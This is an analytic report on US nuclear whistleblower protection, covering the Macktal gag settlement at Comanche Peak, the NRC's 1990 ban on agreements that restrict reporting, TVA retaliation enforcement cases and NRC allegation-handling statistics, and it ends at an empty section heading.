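An employer that loses a retaliation case owes one worker a job, back pay, damages and legal costs. If the plant still needs a licence, that worker may also testify at the licensing hearing, where far more money is at stake. Lacy (1989) explained in the Texas Observer that Texas Utilities, which owned Comanche Peak, could not charge its customers for building the plant until it had an operating licence.

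Suppose a month's delay costs a utility $10 million, and one witness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing it. His silence is then worth $100,000 to the company, even if his retaliation claim is worthless. The company has reason to pay him well, but only if he agrees not to testify.

A dismissed worker had no wages and, in the late 1980s, could wait years for a decision from the Secretary of Labor. Macktal's claim was also weak. The Labor Department's investigators had rejected it, and the Fifth Circuit had ruled in the 1984 Atchison case that the law did not protect reports made only to an employer. For a worker in that position, a modest immediate settlement could be worth more than continuing the case, but the people whom an unreported defect might endanger had no say in the agreement.

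### What Macktal signed

Macktal joined Brown & Root in January 1985 and later led a night crew that inspected the pipes carrying electrical cables. He told managers that crews were not following the procedures for installation and paperwork. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), he also went six times to SAFETEAM, the in-house programme for safety concerns.

On 2 January 1986 Brown & Root gave him a report listing 15 days in 1985 when he had been absent or left early. He replied in writing that managers were applying the rules more strictly to him because he had reported safety problems. He asked to be "relieved of my duties" until government agencies could resolve the matter. The company treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

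On the day of Macktal's Labor Department hearing in November 1986, the judge encouraged the two sides to settle, and their lawyers agreed on $35,000. Macktal, who was unemployed, received $15,000, and his lawyers received $20,000. In a sworn statement in the NRC's files, he said his lawyers had told him to accept the settlement or pay $12,000 in expenses, and that they would withdraw if he did neither. He also said that he changed his mind in December and that the lawyers signed the settlement for him anyway. He later withdrew his complaint about their conduct, and they declined to answer it because of client confidentiality, so the Secretary of Labor never heard their side.

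The third paragraph of the agreement barred Macktal from appearing voluntarily as a witness in any proceeding against the companies involved in Comanche Peak. If subpoenaed, he had to notify Brown & Root and take all reasonable steps to resist. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to do so. They also represented CASE, the citizens' group opposing the plant's licence, so the agreement stopped the group's own lawyers from calling him.

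Macktal could still talk to the NRC's staff, and he had already told them many of his concerns in confidence. But he thought they had not handled the concerns properly, and he wanted to raise the concerns with the licensing board.

Another paragraph of the settlement kept its terms secret. If Macktal revealed them before 1995, Brown & Root could demand its money back with interest and legal fees. Even calling the payment "generous" would count as revealing the terms. The paragraph made no exception for volunteering them to the NRC.

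### Fourteen years of rulings

By law, a nuclear retaliation complaint can be settled only with the Secretary of Labor's consent. In May 1987 the Secretary asked to see Macktal's settlement, but Brown & Root and Macktal's lawyers refused to provide it. Macktal said he learned of the request more than a year later, when he had new lawyers. He then gave the Secretary a copy and asked for the agreement to be set aside.

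| Date | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Secretary of Labor | Struck out the testimony clause and approved the rest |
| February 1991 | Fifth Circuit | The Secretary must accept or reject the agreement as written |
| October 1993 | Secretary of Labor | Rejected the agreement and ordered a hearing |
| January 1998 | Administrative Review Board | Macktal lost his retaliation claim but won some legal fees |
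| January 2001 | Administrative Review Board | Withdrew the legal fees |

The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a settlement needs the agreement of the employee, the employer and the Secretary. If the Secretary removes an important term and enforces the rest, the parties are bound by a deal they never made. The court did not accept pressure from Macktal's own lawyers as a reason to release him from the settlement. He had agreed to the deal and taken the money, and he could take action against the lawyers separately.

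Brown & Root then argued that the clause no longer mattered, because it had promised not to use it to stop Macktal talking to the NRC. In *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), Labor Secretary Robert Reich replied that the promise might not cover other agencies or bind the other companies named in the agreement. He also worried that approval would lead other whistleblowers to think such clauses were lawful.

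Macktal was no longer bound by the agreement, but he still had to prove his original claim. The Administrative Review Board rejected it in *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (1998) because he had not contacted any government agency until after he left the plant. The board also thought that a reasonable employer would have read his note as a resignation.

The Labor Department awarded Macktal about $55,000 in legal fees and costs for defeating the settlement. The Administrative Review Board reversed that award in *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (2001) because he had never filed a complaint about the clause itself. He kept the original $15,000 payment, which he had tried to give up, because the department had no power to order its return.

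### The Senate inquiry of 1989

Macktal's agreement came to light after the Comanche Peak licensing hearings ended in July 1988, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers paid not to testify* (1989). In December 1988 the NRC commissioners wrote that they did "not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulations", as Peterson (1989) reported in *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment*. By late April, with a Senate subcommittee investigating, the NRC was warning plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". A spokesman said the agency had "backed off a little" from its earlier position.

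The subcommittee's staff documented that Gibbs & Hill, also a contractor at Comanche Peak, paid another worker $30,000. They knew of a similar offer to an employee who had raised concerns about Millstone. Senator John Breaux, the chairman, said that paying witnesses to withhold testimony turned licensing into "a sham", according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (1989). The Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation's *Comanche Peak and Rancho Seco nuclear powerplants* (1989) records its hearing on 4 May.

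A much larger deal had ended the licensing hearings. In 1988 Texas Utilities agreed to pay CASE $4.5 million and about 50 whistleblowers a shared $5.5 million, according to The Texas Observer (1989). Senate staff put the number of workers at 11, which the company would not confirm or deny, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram article *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (1989). Its spokeswoman called the restrictions on Macktal "very narrow" and complained that they had led to speculation about the other agreements. Those agreements were not public, so outsiders could not check whether they restricted testimony too.

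The NRC asked power plant licensees, their contractors and major fuel and materials licensees to search their own files. *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (NRC, 1989) reports that the first replies identified more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or questionable wording. Some came from lawsuits in state and federal courts rather than complaints to the Labor Department. The figure is only a rough guide, because some companies had not finished searching, all were reporting on themselves, and some of the questionable clauses may have been harmless.

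### What the 1990 rule forbids

The rule, which for reactors is 10 CFR 50.7(f), took effect on 20 April 1990. It bars any agreement affecting pay or conditions of employment from containing a provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity, including giving the NRC information about possible violations. The rule therefore covers severance agreements and settlements of ordinary lawsuits as well as settlements of retaliation complaints.

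Of the 43 people and organisations that commented, 36 opposed the proposal. Many objected to a requirement that licensees review their contractors' settlements in advance. The NRC dropped that requirement, but licensees remained responsible for what their contractors signed.

The NRC also considered allowing some limits on testimony if the employee could still reach the agency in other ways. It decided against this after the Secretary of Labor ruled on an agreement between Gibbs & Hill and a worker named Polizzi. The agreement expressly let Polizzi take all his safety concerns to the NRC and barred him only from volunteering as a witness in its proceedings, but the Secretary held that even this restriction was against public policy. The NRC concluded that it could not reliably separate acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones, so it banned them all.

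The rule allows some confidentiality. The NRC rejected a proposal to ban all restrictions on whom workers can talk to, so an employer can still ask a worker not to tell newspapers the size of a payment. An employer can also protect trade secrets, but only by requiring employees to tell the NRC that information they hand over may be proprietary. The current version of the NRC's matching rule for nuclear materials also protects reports to the employer.

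Suppose the inspector who reported the bad welds settles her complaint. In one clause, she agrees not to disclose the amount except to her family, her tax adviser and any government agency. This clause should be acceptable, because the amount contains no information about the welds and she can still show the whole agreement to the NRC.

A second clause lets her report any safety concern to the NRC but bars her from testifying voluntarily about the plant. It fails because testifying is also protected activity, and Polizzi's agreement had the same fault. A clause requiring her to give the company a week's notice before contacting the NRC would probably fail too, because it would discourage someone afraid of her former managers, even though it forbids nothing.

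Commissioner James Curtiss supported the rule, but reluctantly, because it applied only to agreements with employees. He argued that if any limit on giving the NRC safety information was unacceptable, it should not matter whether the person who signed was an employee. The rule's wording does not cover a utility's settlement with a citizens' group such as CASE.

### Who checks the agreements

The Labor Department asks whether a settlement is fair, adequate and reasonable, and whether it is against the public interest. The department's *Boudrie v. Commonwealth Edison Co* (1997) noted that the agreement left the employee free to take part in any state or federal proceeding. Members of the public can request settlements in the department's files under the Freedom of Information Act. If the parties have marked parts of a settlement as confidential commercial information, the department must tell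 them about the request.

The NRC checks settlements reached through its own mediation programme. If it finds no forbidden clause, it closes the matter and sends the company a standard letter saying it will not investigate the alleged retaliation. This gives employers a lawful reason to settle, but the NRC never finds out whether the retaliation happened. Nobody routinely reviews severance agreements with workers who have filed no complaint.

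### Enforcement since 1990

John Delcore supervised electrical work at Millstone for a contractor, W. J. Barney, until 1987. He sued Barney and the plant's operator, and settlement talks began in December 1988. The companies offered an agreement that would have restricted his dealings with courts and government agencies, and the talks broke down when he refused the restrictions. He complained to the Labor Department about the offer itself.

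In 1996 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut and neighbouring states, upheld the Secretary of Labor's decision for Delcore. Judge Gerald Heaney wrote in *Connecticut Light & Power v. Secretary of Labor* that merely offering such an agreement breaks the law. Judge Walker dissented, arguing that an offer is not an adverse employment action and that a former employee is not an "employee" under the statute.

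Walker's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the majority's makes the law more useful. If an employer breaks the law only when a worker signs, it risks little by asking every worker to sign, and those who do have been paid not to complain.

The NRC was still finding forbidden clauses decades later. In May 2024 it cited Holtec International, owner of the closed Indian Point plant in New York, over severance agreements with employees who left in 2022 and 2023. The wording would have restricted or discouraged them from testifying, according to Zambito (2024), a reporter for the news site Lohud. Investigators found no evidence that the agreements had stopped anyone from reporting a problem, but they thought the language was "ingrained in corporate documents" and might be in use at other Holtec sites. The company said it had corrected the wording for future agreements.

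Holtec may have copied a standard form without any particular defect in mind. The clause could still do harm, because a former employee who reads it cannot tell that it is void. The lack of evidence that it silenced anyone is not very reassuring, since a worker who obeyed it would have had no reason to contact the NRC.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that some of the NRC's own nondisclosure agreements lacked the wording that federal law requires to preserve employees' right to report wrongdoing. As a result, the NRC could not enforce its agreements on classified information with more than 1,800 employees who had joined before July 2013.

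### The case for confidential settlements

The NRC supports settlements in general because they can compensate employees without a long case. Confidentiality can also benefit a worker more than the company. Brown & Root promised to seal Macktal's personnel file, record that he had resigned for personal reasons, and tell future employers only his dates of employment, job titles and pay. An inspector who wants another job in the industry may value such promises more than a few thousand dollars.

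The Texas Observer (1989) reported that Juanita Ellis, who led CASE, said a letter from a Texas Utilities executive mattered most in her decision to settle. In it, the executive promised that she could continue to monitor the plant and acknowledged that CASE had revealed design deficiencies that the company and outside experts had not fully recognised. Under the settlement, she and a CASE lawyer gained seats on the committee overseeing safety at Comanche Peak. This access may have been more useful than another year of hearings, but the settlement also left the public without a hearing on the licence.

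These are good reasons to let the parties keep the payment and the quarrel private, but they don't justify limiting what a worker may tell the regulator, since a neutral reference works just as well without such limits. The ban does leave some workers worse off, because an employer that cannot buy silence will pay only what the retaliation claim is worth, which might be nothing for someone with a claim as weak as Macktal's.

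## NRC penalties for retaliation and the record of the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Labor Department compensates workers who face retaliation, while the NRC can fine their employers under 10 CFR 50.7 and ban the managers responsible from nuclear work under a companion rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility with three nuclear plants, has been fighting such penalties since the 1990s. In August 2020 the NRC's staff proposed fining TVA $606,942 over its treatment of two employees and banned one of its executives for five years. The staff had withdrawn both the fine and the ban by November 2021.

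### From investigation to penalty

A case starts with the NRC's Office of Investigations, whose agents interview witnesses and collect documents. If they find an apparent violation, enforcement staff notify the company and any manager they suspect. Both can dispute the findings at a predecisional enforcement conference, held before the staff decide what to do.

The staff must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer took an "adverse action" against the employee, and that it did so because of the protected activity. The burden of proof is the same as at the Labor Department.

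If NRC staff conclude that the company broke the rule against retaliation, they issue a notice of violation with a severity level, from IV for minor violations to I for the most serious. Violations at levels I to III can bring a fine. In retaliation cases, the level depends largely on the rank of the manager responsible and on what happened to the employee. The level can be higher if the violation was deliberate or if the employer retaliated because the employee had contacted the NRC.

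The company has 30 days to pay or protest the fine. If the NRC staff reject its protest, they order it to pay, and the company can then ask for a hearing before a three-judge NRC licensing board. The board considers the case afresh, so the staff have to prove it, and they sometimes lose. The board can cancel or reduce the fine but cannot raise it. The five commissioners can review the board's decision.

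Managers face a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.5, which forbids deliberate misconduct. NRC staff can send a manager a notice of violation or ban the manager from NRC-licensed work. A ban can take effect before any hearing if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires it.

Since 2004 the NRC has also used mediation to settle enforcement cases. The mediator cannot impose a decision. If the two sides agree, the NRC puts the company's promises into a binding confirmatory order.

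### Gary Fiser and the reduced fine

In an early case, the NRC's staff proposed fining TVA based on the Secretary of Labor's finding that TVA had refused to hire a former employee because of that person's history of raising safety concerns. The NRC held back the fine while TVA appealed. In January 1998 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and neighbouring states, reversed the Secretary's finding, which left the fine without a basis.

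The next case concerned Gary Fiser, who worked on reactor chemistry. In the early 1990s he questioned whether TVA had properly resolved a problem with the settings of radiation monitors. He also disagreed with a vice-president over whether an NRC requirement for analysing samples after an accident applied to the Sequoyah plant. In 1993 he filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and he and two colleagues wrote to a US senator. In the summer of 1996, during a reorganisation that affected thousands of jobs, TVA chose someone else for a chemistry manager's job he wanted at Sequoyah.

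The NRC's investigators examined the decision from April 1998 to August 1999, according to the *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2000). The staff proposed a $110,000 fine and cited two managers. After a 25-day hearing, two of the three judges on the licensing board agreed in 2003 that retaliation had played some part, but they cut the fine to $44,000. Fiser's performance appeared to them to have played a large part too, and they thought TVA might not have known in 1996 that the NRC would punish a decision in which retaliation was only a minor motive. The third judge concluded that the staff had not proved retaliation at all.

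In the *Memorandum and Order* (2004), the NRC's commissioners reviewed the case, which was the first fine for retaliation that the agency had fully adjudicated. They ruled that such cases should follow the burden of proof in Section 211, not the tests that courts use for other employment discrimination. They also confirmed that employees did not have to be right about a concern to be protected, and held that employees did not lose protection by failing to file the correct form.

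But the commissioners also narrowed Fiser's case. They held that helping to resolve a problem someone else had raised was not protected activity, since otherwise almost any engineer who disliked a personnel decision could bring a claim. They excluded other activities because the staff had left them out of the notice of violation. They said they would otherwise have counted one of these, Fiser's refusal to write a procedure that he expected the plant to break whenever a computer failed.

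That left three protected activities, the latest from 1993, and a new board had to decide whether they had contributed to TVA's 1996 decision to pass Fiser over. Eight years after that decision, the case still had no final result.

### Promises instead of fines

In December 2009 TVA settled two cases from its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama through mediation. In one, a contractor lost his job in 2005, apparently in part because he had accused his manager of being "too close to the line organization" to work independently. In the other, TVA demoted a foreman in 2008, apparently because he asked why managers had not ordered fitness-for-duty tests for two people involved in an altercation.

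TVA promised to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation before taking it, to tell employees at all its nuclear plants about their right to raise concerns, and to carry out two more independent surveys of its safety culture. In return, the NRC staff issued no fine or notice of violation. The NRC (2009) argued that mediation often produces broader and longer-lasting improvements than a single fine.

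TVA's later record only weakly supports that argument. In July 2017 the NRC issued another order covering all three plants (*Confirmatory Order*, 2017), and the dispute behind the 2020 fine began less than eight months later. In 2020 the NRC was still inspecting the work environment at TVA's headquarters and plants, although it reported progress at Watts Bar, where workers had raised thousands of concerns in the 1980s.

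### A harassment complaint and two departures

On 9 March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, filed a written complaint accusing several colleagues of trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Michael McBrearty, the licensing manager at Sequoyah, and Beth Wetzel, a manager who reported to Henderson. Henderson believed McBrearty had targeted her because she had started an investigation into whether his relationship with another employee was too close.

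McBrearty had told TVA's employee concerns programme that Henderson was creating a chilled work environment, and had questioned TVA's response to two minor violations. Henderson's complaint cited these reports as examples of harassment, according to the notice of violation that NRC official Solorio (2020) sent her with his *Final Letter*. The complaint also named Wetzel as the possible source of an allegation that had led the NRC to inspect the department.

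John Slater, a TVA lawyer, investigated and concluded in May that McBrearty had harassed Henderson and retaliated against her, in breach of federal law and company policy. TVA put McBrearty on leave with full pay for 83 days, until he resigned to take a job overseas. Tennessee Valley Authority's *Motion for Summary Disposition of Violations 1, 2, and 3* (2021) explains that a plant vice-president had feared the dispute could "get physical".

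Wetzel had meanwhile gone on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. In May she emailed Joseph Shea, the vice-president Henderson reported to, that Henderson was using TVA's procedures "as punitive and retaliatory tools". She repeated the criticism in June and July. Slater found some of her accusations unsubstantiated and others too vague to investigate, and he called the repetition disrespectful. Other TVA lawyers recommended ending her employment.

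Shea took the proposal to an Executive Review Board, a group of TVA staff who check whether proposed discipline is retaliatory. TVA had promised this kind of review in 2009. The board found no retaliation. Wetzel signed a no-fault separation agreement in December but withdrew her signature six days later. TVA fired her on 14 January 2019.

The NRC's staff concluded that TVA had used the investigation and the review as cover for retaliation. This conclusion had some support within TVA, whose employee concerns programme had found that Henderson's behaviour could discourage people from raising safety concerns. The staff alleged four violations and set the fine at $303,471 for each employee. The NRC's *Evaluation and Conclusion* refused to reduce it, partly because TVA had offered no training on raising concerns and had not dealt with its failure to follow the programme's recommendations.

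| Violation | Alleged retaliation | Licensing board's ruling, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henderson's complaint about McBrearty and the investigation that followed | Rejected |
| 2 | McBrearty's paid leave | Rejected |
| 3 | Henderson's complaint about Wetzel and the investigation that followed | Rejected |
| 4 | Wetzel's paid leave and her firing | Leave rejected; firing left for a hearing |

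### The ban on Joseph Shea

The cases against individuals failed first. The staff had banned Shea with immediate effect, and TVA moved him to a job outside its licensed nuclear work. On 3 November 2020, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board voted 2–1 to set aside the ban's immediate effect (*Memorandum and Order*, 2020).

The majority held that deliberate misconduct requires actual knowledge, so the staff had to offer evidence that Shea knew firing Wetzel would break the retaliation rule, and carelessness about the rule was not enough. Five years earlier, in the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the commissioners had decided against extending the definition to "deliberate ignorance". The staff admitted they had no direct evidence of Shea's intent. TVA's lawyers and its review board had approved the firing, which supported Shea's claim that he thought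 he was acting properly.

Judge William Froehlich dissented. At this stage, he wrote, the staff needed only something like the probable cause that justifies an arrest. They had sworn statements from more than twenty people, and nobody disputed that Shea knew the rules. Froehlich thought the board should hear the witnesses before deciding how much weight to give the company's internal reports.

The majority had good reason to be cautious, since an immediate ban can damage a manager's career before a hearing. But its approach makes it hard to ban executives who take legal advice before firing someone, unless the staff can show early that the advice was a sham. The commissioners unanimously upheld the decision in January 2021. A week later the staff dropped the case against Shea and withdrew Henderson's notice. They also lowered the severity of three of the four violations against TVA but left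 the fine unchanged.

### Whether a colleague's complaint can be retaliation

On 3 November 2021, a different board of three judges unanimously rejected most of the case against TVA without deciding anyone's motives. The judges found that most of what the NRC staff called retaliation did not count as an adverse action (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, *Memorandum and Order*, 2021).

Section 211 forbids discrimination in an employee's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The judges reasoned that neither the filing of Henderson's complaint nor the investigation changed any of these. They knew of no court that had treated one employee's complaint about another as such a change. They also asked how an employer could know whether protected activity had prompted a complaint before investigating it. On paid leave, they followed federal appeals courts in holding that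 a suspension on full pay is not, by itself, an adverse action.

The staff had proposed a broader test, which asks whether an action would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. The Supreme Court adopted that test in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006) for the retaliation provision of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. That provision protects people who complain, and it is not limited to retaliation in the terms of employment. Section 211 is worded almost identically to a different provision of Title VII, which forbids discrimination by race or sex in the terms of employment, so the judges applied the narrower rule.

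This reading of the text is persuasive, but in practice it leaves a gap. A manager can list an employee's safety reports as misconduct and set off months of investigation and absence from work, and co-workers may well conclude that reporting safety problems is risky. OSHA's investigators also use a different test for the same statute, one that resembles the NRC staff's proposal. A worker on paid leave might therefore have a case at the Labor Department that the NRC would reject.

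TVA objected that, under the staff's theory, employees might be afraid to report harassment because filing a complaint could itself be a violation. TVA also argued that Henderson's earlier concern about McBrearty's relationship was protected activity, much like the Browns Ferry contractor's concern about his manager's independence. If so, her complaint was a report of retaliation, and TVA had to investigate it.

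Wetzel's firing was plainly an adverse action, so the judges left that charge for a hearing on TVA's motives. They called the staff's evidence so far "scant", but thought witnesses might settle some disputed facts, including whether the Executive Review Board knew she might have contacted the NRC.

The hearing never took place. On 8 November the NRC staff withdrew the remaining charge and the whole fine. In their letter, *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021), the staff said only that they had reviewed the ruling. As a result, nobody decided whether TVA had fired Wetzel for raising concerns, and the commissioners never reviewed the judges' definition of an adverse action. Law firms that advise the industry still treated the judges' ruling as important, and Pillsbury, which had represented TVA, called it a "key ruling" in *NRC Rescinds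 Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021).

### What a fine costs a utility

The 2020 fine over McBrearty and Wetzel was about three times the total that the NRC proposed in an average year from 2014 to 2018 for violations of all kinds. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the yearly average was just over $200,000.

The fine was still small compared with the value of a reactor's output. If a reactor produces 1,100 megawatts and the electricity is worth $30 per megawatt-hour, a day's output is worth $792,000, so the fine equals the value of about 18 hours of operation. The $110,000 fine proposed in Fiser's case was smaller. At Millstone in the 1990s, replacement power for a shut reactor cost about $500,000 a day, so that fine would have paid for little more than five hours of replacement power.

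Such a sum would not deter a company that wanted to silence an employee whose report might shut a reactor for a week. Publicity, legal costs and the threat to individual managers probably matter more, so the failure of the case against Shea is more important than the loss of the money.

In November 2020, the NRC announced a larger set of fines against TVA, totalling $903,471, over the startup of a Watts Bar reactor in November 2015. According to the NRC (2020), operators did not follow procedures or properly record what they had done. These fines were not for retaliation, and the withdrawal of the retaliation case did not affect them.

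### Less retaliation or harder cases

The NRC proposed no fine against any reactor licensee in 2025, for retaliation or anything else. It took 71 enforcement actions at the more serious levels that year, 23 of them involving operating reactors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Twelve of the 71 carried proposed fines, totalling $203,400. The NRC considers the high share of notices without fines a good sign because it suggests that licensees find and correct their own violations.

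As of June 2026, the NRC's current rewrite of its regulations had not changed 10 CFR 50.7. *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026), which summarizes that month's security proposals, does not mention employee protection.

The lack of fines could mean that retaliation has become rarer. Nuclear workers now file far fewer retaliation complaints with the Labor Department than they did in the early 1990s, and some companies check disciplinary decisions in advance. But retaliation has also become harder to punish. Since 2021, NRC staff have had reason to avoid cases that involve only an investigation or paid leave, and a case settled through mediation may produce neither a fine nor a finding.

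TVA's history supports the second explanation more directly. In both the Fiser case and the 2020 case, the staff investigated for more than a year and concluded that TVA had retaliated, but could not sustain the full penalty. These cases show that the number of fines is a poor measure of how often retaliation happens. They do not prove that the staff were right, since one judge in the Fiser case saw no proof of retaliation and the 2021 board considered the evidence about Wetzel weak.

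Internal review boards may contribute to both trends. A manager who has to justify a dismissal to colleagues may decide against an unfair one. If the board approves the dismissal, the company has documents stating that the decision was unrelated to safety concerns, and the NRC's staff then have to prove otherwise.

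## What the NRC's allegation records show

Far more people take a safety concern to the NRC than file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. The agency received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The NRC substantiates roughly a fifth of the concerns about reactors. Almost all the reports about reactors from outside the agency seem to come from current or former plant workers.

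### How the NRC handles an allegation

The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), also called Management Directive 8.8, sets out the procedure. Suppose the inspector who found the bad welds phones the agency. Any NRC employee can take her call, however minor her concern. The employee asks for details and a name, and tells her that the NRC does not accept information off the record. If she refuses to leave a number, the employee can note the one on the caller display but should tell her. NRC staff can also open a file on a claim they see in a newspaper or on social media.

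The employee should pass the report to an allegation coordinator within five days. A review board of at least three people, led by a senior manager, normally meets within 30 days. If the allegation involves retaliation or deliberate wrongdoing, an investigator and a lawyer should also attend. Staff generally do not check the claim or discuss it with the licensee before the board meets, but if the danger is urgent, they contact the licensee immediately.

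The board judges how much each concern matters for safety and decides how to check it. It can send NRC inspectors, have NRC engineers review the problem, ask the licensee to respond, or bring in the Office of Investigations. The inspector who raised the concerns should receive a letter within about 30 days that restates them, so she can see whether the NRC has understood them.

The NRC aims to finish simple cases within six months, and it should update the person who raised the concern every six months if the case takes longer, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. Some cases take much longer. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 81 unfinished allegations about operating reactors at the end of June 2026. At least two of them, about the Clinton plant in Illinois, dated from 2024 or earlier.

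The case ends with a closure letter that gives the NRC's conclusion on each concern and explains how staff reached it. If the welds look as the inspector described but meet every requirement, the NRC should acknowledge in the letter that her facts were right and explain why it did not substantiate the concern. The board can also close a concern because it has too little information to decide. Security guards may learn the least, because if a guard reports a weakness that other plants might share, the NRC repeats the concern in the letter but omits its findings in case an attacker could use them.

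### Protecting the worker's name

NRC staff share the inspector's name only with colleagues who need it. They label her file with a number and neither confirm nor deny to the licensee that she made an allegation. Inspection reports discuss the welds without mentioning that anyone complained about them. The NRC accepts anonymous reports but prefers to know the source, partly so that it can check it has understood the claim before sending its inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' guide *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

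This protection of identity has limits, which staff should explain at the start. The NRC may reveal a name to deal with an urgent danger, obey a court order, inform Congress or support an enforcement hearing. Its investigators may also reveal a name when necessary in a case of deliberate wrongdoing. A worker who speaks publicly about a concern can lose the protection too. Someone who will not talk on these terms can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, but the NRC does not offer one for retaliation claims.

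A worker can report a safety problem, such as a bad weld, in secret, but cannot do the same with a retaliation claim, because investigators cannot ask an employer why it dismissed someone without naming the person. The NRC therefore discloses the worker's identity when it investigates retaliation, and normally does not investigate if the worker wants to stay anonymous.

In other cases, the NRC may reveal a worker's name only if the worker consents and the disclosure is necessary to evaluate the allegation or support the agency's mission. The second condition might have protected Kei Sugaoka in Japan.

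The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most of the hospitals and firms that use radioactive materials, because in a small workplace even a count could help an employer work out who complained.

### Why referral to the licensee is controversial

Under the directive, staff should ask the licensee for information "whenever possible and appropriate". The NRC describes the concern in a letter that doesn't name the worker and asks for a written report. It expects the licensee to use qualified, independent reviewers and to justify the number of people they interviewed or welds they examined.

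Staff should make reasonable efforts to tell the worker before the board sends a letter describing the allegation. Unless the danger is urgent, the board should generally not send the letter if the description would identify a worker who objects, if the allegation is against senior managers, or if the letter could spoil an investigation.

NRC staff must then check the licensee's answer. They can do their own inspection, but the directive also accepts much lighter checks, such as confirming that the procedures and calculations the answer cites exist and apply to the problem.

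In a 2009 letter to the NRC, the watchdog group POGO objected to the agency's policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to licensees. POGO wanted as few referrals as possible. It argued that people go to the regulator because they have already tried the company or are afraid of it, and that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own managers. The NRC can also compel witnesses to testify, which a licensee cannot do. POGO accepted that its proposal would cost the agency more, and that licensees had to be involved when the danger was immediate.

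The NRC's reason for referring allegations to the licensee is that the licensee is responsible for safety and has the staff, records and equipment to fix a problem quickly. The licensee also learns something about its workplace when an employee takes a concern outside the company.

Both arguments have merit, but referring an allegation to the licensee makes more sense for a physical defect, such as a bad weld, than for misconduct, such as guards sleeping on duty. The weld will still be there after managers hear about it, so an NRC inspector can check the licensee's answer against it. Misconduct can stop as soon as managers start asking questions. The person who reported sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania advised the NRC to make a surprise inspection, but according to POGO the agency did not follow the advice.

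The NRC's current policy is worded more cautiously than the one POGO criticised. But the NRC's 2024 report does not include the share of allegations the agency referred to licensees, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the agency's conclusions rely mainly on a licensee's own review.

### The offer of mediation

If an inspector says she lost her job for reporting problems with welds, the review board first decides whether she has made a prima facie showing of retaliation, much as OSHA does when it receives a complaint.

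If she has, the NRC normally offers mediation before it investigates. The two sides aim to settle within 90 days, and either can leave at any time. If they reach a lawful settlement, the NRC drops the retaliation claim. If mediation fails or the employer refuses it, she can still ask for an investigation.

The Labor Department's 180-day deadline for filing a complaint keeps running during mediation, and the directive requires staff to warn the worker about this. POGO reported in 2009 that some workers had chosen mediation without understanding that a settlement would end the NRC's involvement.

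The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and the parties agreed to it in eight of those cases. By mid-April 2025, only one case mediated in 2024 had settled and two were still open. In the past, about half of mediated cases have settled. The NRC argues that mediation can limit the damage a dispute does to a workplace sooner than an investigation, which can take up to a year.

### How many allegations the NRC receives

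The annual number of allegations fell from 2015, began to rise in 2021, and by 2023 was back to about its 2018 level. The count includes allegations about nuclear materials and suppliers as well as reactors. Some did not come from whistleblowers, because the NRC also opens a file when its own inspectors suspect deliberate wrongdoing or when a company reports its own staff. Companies supplied 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

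The plant-by-plant figures in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) are more useful for counting reports from outside the agency about operating reactors. The table below adds them up and compares them with the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026), which counts allegations with at least one substantiated concern.

| Year received | Allegations about operating reactors | At least one concern substantiated by May 2026 | Share |
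|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 169 | 30 | 18% |
| 2023 | 194 | 50 | 26% |
| 2024 | 167 | 23 | 14% |
| 2025 | 138 | 24 | 17% |

The shares for recent years could still rise because the NRC has not finished every case. A newer NRC table shows about 108 allegations in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of roughly 144 for the year. The NRC labels this table as covering only workers and anonymous sources, but the table's figures for earlier years almost exactly match those for all outside sources.

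Allegations nationwide fell by 31 between 2022 and 2025, and the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia made up 25 of that drop. They accounted for 29 allegations in 2022, while construction was still under way, and 4 in 2025. The lower national total is therefore weak evidence of any change at other plants.

Allegations were much more common in the 1990s. Millstone alone accounted for 74 in 1997, more than half as many as all the country's operating reactors in 2025. Retaliation allegations have also fallen, from about 144 a year at power reactors between 1990 and 1992. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 88 at operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026, but includes only those with a prima facie showing. If about two in five met that standard throughout the period, as in 2024, the total would be around 215, or 48 a year. That rough estimate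 is about a third of the rate in the early 1990s.

### Who reports and what they report

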